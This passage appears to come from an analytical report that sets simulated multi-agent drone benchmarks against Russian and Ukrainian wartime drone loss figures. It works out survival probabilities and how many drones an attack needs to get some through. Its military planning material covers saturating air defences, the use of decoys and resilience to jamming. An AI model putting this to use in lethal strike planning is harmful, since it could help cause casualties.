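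| Period in 2026 | Drones counted | What counts as stopped | Share of launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | long-range drones | intercepted | 87% |
| April | long-range drones | intercepted | 89% |
| October | 6,473 Shaheds | shot down or otherwise neutralised | 75% |
| 29 October – 4 November | 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones near the front | shot down | 91% |
| 22–28 November | over 1,900 Shaheds, Gerberas and decoys | shot down or jammed | 83% |

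These are one side's wartime claims about the other side's drones. The rows also differ in what they count, so the drop from April to October may partly reflect a narrower count.

Loss rates depend heavily on the type of drone. In October, Ukraine stopped 89% of conventional Shaheds but only 66% of the jet-powered ones, which fly much faster. The overall rate was 75%, which implies that about 60% of the Shaheds were jets. In the last week of November, Ukraine stopped 77% of jets and 91% of other drones. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jets escaped, compared with roughly 70 other drones. Some types in a mixed force are therefore more likely to survive than others, but benchmarks that pick the failed agent at random give every type the same risk.

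A drone that gets past the defences may still miss its target. In March, 671 long-range drones got through and Ukraine's air force reported 515 strike locations, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. In April, the foundation counted 722 such drones and 595 targets hit. Several drones can strike the same place, so these figures don't give an exact hit rate.

Ukraine's long-range drones face comparable losses at well-defended sites. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises a RUSI study based partly on interviews with Ukrainian officers. Typically, about 10 of the 100 to 150 drones launched at such a site reach it, so 90 to 93% do not. The estimate applies only to sites that Russia has chosen to protect, and Ukraine has become increasingly good at striking the many others.

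### A total of 260,000

Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in August that its forces had neutralised more than 260,000 Russian drones since the start of 2026, about 195,000 of them fixed-wing and 66,000 multirotor. This is the largest figure in circulation, but it is a count rather than a loss rate. It comes from engagements logged in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield command system, according to UK Defence Journal (2026). A fund within the Ukrainian government checked the records, but nobody has verified them independently.

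The ministry did not say how many such drones Russia launched in that period. If Russia launched 300,000, Ukraine stopped 87% of them, and if it launched a million, only 26%. Using a launch count from another source can be badly misleading. DELTA's July figures come to about 1,950 neutralised drones a day, which is 12% of the 16,000 to 17,000 daily launches given in Small Wars Journal and far below 80 to 90%. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because the launch count may include Ukraine's own drones and the neutralised count excludes drones that break down by themselves.

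The General Staff keeps a separate tally, which rose by 1,835 drones on one day in mid-August. UK Defence Journal warns against treating the two counts as equivalent. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that tallies official statements, reports that Russia claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026. The Russian ministry also publishes only its claimed kills, so an interception rate can't be calculated from its figures.

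### Eight drones at combat loss rates

Suppose eight drones set out and each has the same independent chance ℓ of being lost. The probability that exactly s survive is

P(s) = C(8, s) (1 − ℓ)ˢ ℓ⁸⁻ˢ.

The table applies this to the highest StarCraft crash rate and to the combat estimates. The last two rows count every drone that fails its mission as lost.

| Loss per drone | Where the rate comes from | Average survivors | At most one lost | At least four survive | At least one survives |
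|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | highest StarCraft crash rate | 7.2 | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 17% | fixed-wing flight, 2022 | 6.7 | 60% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 33% | quadcopter flight, 2022 | 5.3 | 20% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | small drones, lower estimate | 1.6 | under 0.01% | 5.6% | 83% |
| 90% | small drones, upper estimate | 0.8 | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 57% |

At the quadcopter rate, at least two drones are lost in four-fifths of missions, so a test with one failed agent covers only the remaining fifth. In StarCraft, no method that Lee, Kang and colleagues tried could win with two frozen units on maps with eight agents or fewer. At an 80% loss rate, a team almost never loses only one member, so results for a single failure barely apply.

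A benchmark average can't simply be extended to these loss rates either. In the invented example where a team of eight drones succeeds in only 10% of missions with three or more losses, overall success was 79% at a loss rate of 10%. At a loss rate of 80%, overall success falls to about 10% because almost every mission loses three or more drones, and existing tests cover such missions least.

The timing of losses narrows the gap somewhat, because the StarCraft agents crash at the first step while drones are lost throughout a flight. If the danger is constant, losing 80% of the drones removes about 50% of the team's working time, losing 33% removes 18%, and losing 17% removes just under 9%. By this measure, a 10% crash rate roughly matches the losses on a fixed-wing reconnaissance flight in 2022 but is still far below the highest estimates.

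How much a mission suffers from losing a drone depends heavily on what the drone was doing when the enemy hit it. A drone that sends live video has already delivered some information, while one that flies in radio silence and stores its pictures delivers nothing if it goes down on the way home.

Mission length also affects the comparison. If each step lasts one second, the highest risk in Lamenza and colleagues' main tests (0.002 per step) means that about 6% of drones would fail in a 31-second mission, but 91% would fail in a 20-minute flight. A real quadcopter with a 33% chance of being lost in a 20-minute flight faces a risk of about 0.0003 per second. The simulated drones therefore faced a higher risk per second than the real ones, but few failed because their missions were so short.

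### Losses that come together

The survivor table assumes that drones fail independently, but in combat they often do not. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that interception rates in February ranged from 72% to 94%, depending on the region and the type of attack. If half of all missions faced a loss rate of 72% and the other half 94%, the average would be 83%, but the results would differ from those of a uniform 83% loss rate.

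| Loss rate for eight drones | No survivors | At least four survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 83% on every mission | 23% | 3% |
| 72% on half of missions, 94% on the other half | 34% | 8% |

Total loss and fairly light loss both become more common. A team trained only for the average would rarely meet it.

Shared equipment makes drones even more likely to fail together. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that Russian forces sometimes struck the ground control station, which can end the mission for every drone connected to it. Drones on the same radio frequency are also vulnerable to the same jammer. Molloy reports that FPV drones spread from two main frequency bands in 2023 to a range of 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than the available jammers could cover. A team split across several frequencies would probably lose fewer members at once, but its members might find it harder to exchange messages.

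The number of drones in an attack can change the loss rate too. Suppose a site can stop 90 drones before its missiles run out. It would stop 90% of an attack by 100 drones, but all of an attack by eight. A planner who gave each of the eight an independent 90% chance of being lost, based on the larger attack, would calculate a 57% chance that at least one gets through.

Larger attacks do not always overwhelm the defence. On each of four nights in February when Russia launched around 400 drones, Ukraine intercepted at least 89% of them, slightly above the month's average. Those drones may have been spread over many regions, whereas Militarnyi describes attacks of more than 100 drones along a single axis.

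An enemy also chooses its targets, and neither removing drones at random nor making one teammate hostile reproduces this. A suitable test would let an opponent with a limited number of shots choose which drones to remove, and would train a new opponent against each team.

### Pilots, win rates and surplus drones

Most of the loss figures also do not apply to a learned team, because FPV drones have human pilots and many fly singly. When one goes down, no teammate is left following a policy that was trained with it present, so the coordination losses seen in StarCraft do not arise in the same way. The operators can also decide to send another drone.

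A learned team might do better or worse than piloted drones in the same airspace. With decentralised execution, it would not need a pilot link that could be jammed. Jamming would still harm it if it disrupted satellite navigation or messages between teammates that its policy depended on. Drones that fly close together to cooperate may also be easier to find and destroy as a group.

Benchmarks and combat also define success differently. A StarCraft team wins by killing every enemy unit, regardless of how many of its own die. A drone attack might succeed by hitting one fuel tank. According to Militarnyi, Ukraine often favours targets where flammable material lets a few drones cause cascading damage. A reconnaissance team may succeed by finding an artillery battery a few minutes sooner, which a win rate doesn't measure. A team that wins 20% of simulated battles after heavy losses could be adequate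 for a single strike but useless for keeping an area under observation.

Some drones are not expected to reach the target. Militarnyi reports that an attack on a heavily defended target often needs more than 100 drones just to exhaust the air defences before cruise missiles or large strike drones follow. Russia mixes decoys into its attacks, and a decoy that draws a missile has served its purpose, although it counts towards the 83% in the November figures. A benchmark should therefore base the reward on the effect on the target, because a penalty for every lost drone would teach the team to avoid losses that the plan requires.

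### Tasks that one survivor can finish

Heavy losses matter much less when any one drone can complete the mission, as F-MADDPG's drones usually could in data harvesting. But that simulator never removed the last drone, whereas real defences can. If each of eight drones independently has an 80% chance of being lost at the start, all eight are lost in 17% of missions, so no policy could succeed in more than 83%. With a 90% chance of loss, the limit is 57%.

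Sending more drones raises these limits. The table shows how many must set out if losses are independent.

| Requirement | At a 10% loss | At an 80% loss | At a 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one survivor in 99% of missions | 2 | 21 | 44 |
| At least four survivors in 90% of missions | 5 | 32 | 65 |

Twenty-one drones may be affordable if the model is cheap. Libertad Digital cites an expert who put the price of a basic Molniya at about $1,500 in May 2026, so 21 would cost about $31,500. A Lancet may cost up to $68,000, so 21 could cost up to about $1.4 million. Extra drones help less than the table suggests when losses are correlated, because a single jammer or an especially well-defended route can stop them all.

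Learned coordination could be valuable even when nearly all drones are shot down. If 100 drones attack and 10 arrive, a policy that gets two more through lowers the loss rate only from 90% to 88% but increases arrivals by a fifth. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, the range Militarnyi gives, the cost per arrival would fall from $200,000–$800,000 to $167,000–$667,000. This two-point improvement would be worth having in a large attack, but a StarCraft comparison with five training runs would be too noisy to detect it.

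It is uncertain whether existing training methods can produce a policy that still works when a group of 32 shrinks to six. F-MADDPG was trained on teams of up to eight, so its results do not cover that case. Training examples are also harder to choose for large groups. The policy must be trained on a nearly full team, a handful of survivors and the sudden change from one to the other. Drawing starting team sizes at random covers both team sizes but not the sudden change. The data-harvesting task did not require training on sudden losses, but a task with fixed roles or long-term plans might.

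### Swarms outside the simulator

None of the combat counts above separates drones that coordinate through a learned policy from other drones, so they cannot show how such a team behaves after losing members or whether anyone has used one in battle.

The terminology is also confusing. CSIS writes that Russia is improving its "swarm coordination", but a large attack can follow routes and timings set before launch, without any drone reacting to the loss of another. Molloy describes growing use of AI in guidance, targeting, navigation and obstacle avoidance, all of which can help a drone that flies alone. An FPV drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres is more resistant to jamming, but it has not learned to take over a teammate's work.

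One Russian tactic keeps a mission going after the loss of a drone. A fixed-wing Molniya carries a smaller FPV drone to a release point, where the Molniya lands or Ukrainian jamming suppresses it. The FPV drone then leaves the airframe and continues to the target. Molloy reports that observers have seen this tactic at the front. The backup is planned from the start, so the FPV drone does not need to detect an unexpected failure or choose a new role.

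The hardware evidence for learned teams is much more limited. The trials with ten e-puck2 robots included a hostile teammate, but no robot was destroyed during the runs, and the team had no outside opponent. The patrolling method that Goeckner, Li and colleagues tested on physical robots redistributes work after a loss, but it uses a hand-written rule to do so.

A flight test could fill much of this gap without live fire. The organisers could order randomly chosen drones to land at unannounced moments, then repeat the test with an opponent choosing which ones. They would need to report the number of drones launched, the time and cause of each loss, the result for each number of survivors, and every human intervention. Flying the same missions with preplanned routes, and again with a simple rule for reassigning work, would show whether learning had contributed anything. To compare the results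 with losses in the war, the organisers would have to remove a third of the drones in some runs and four-fifths in others.
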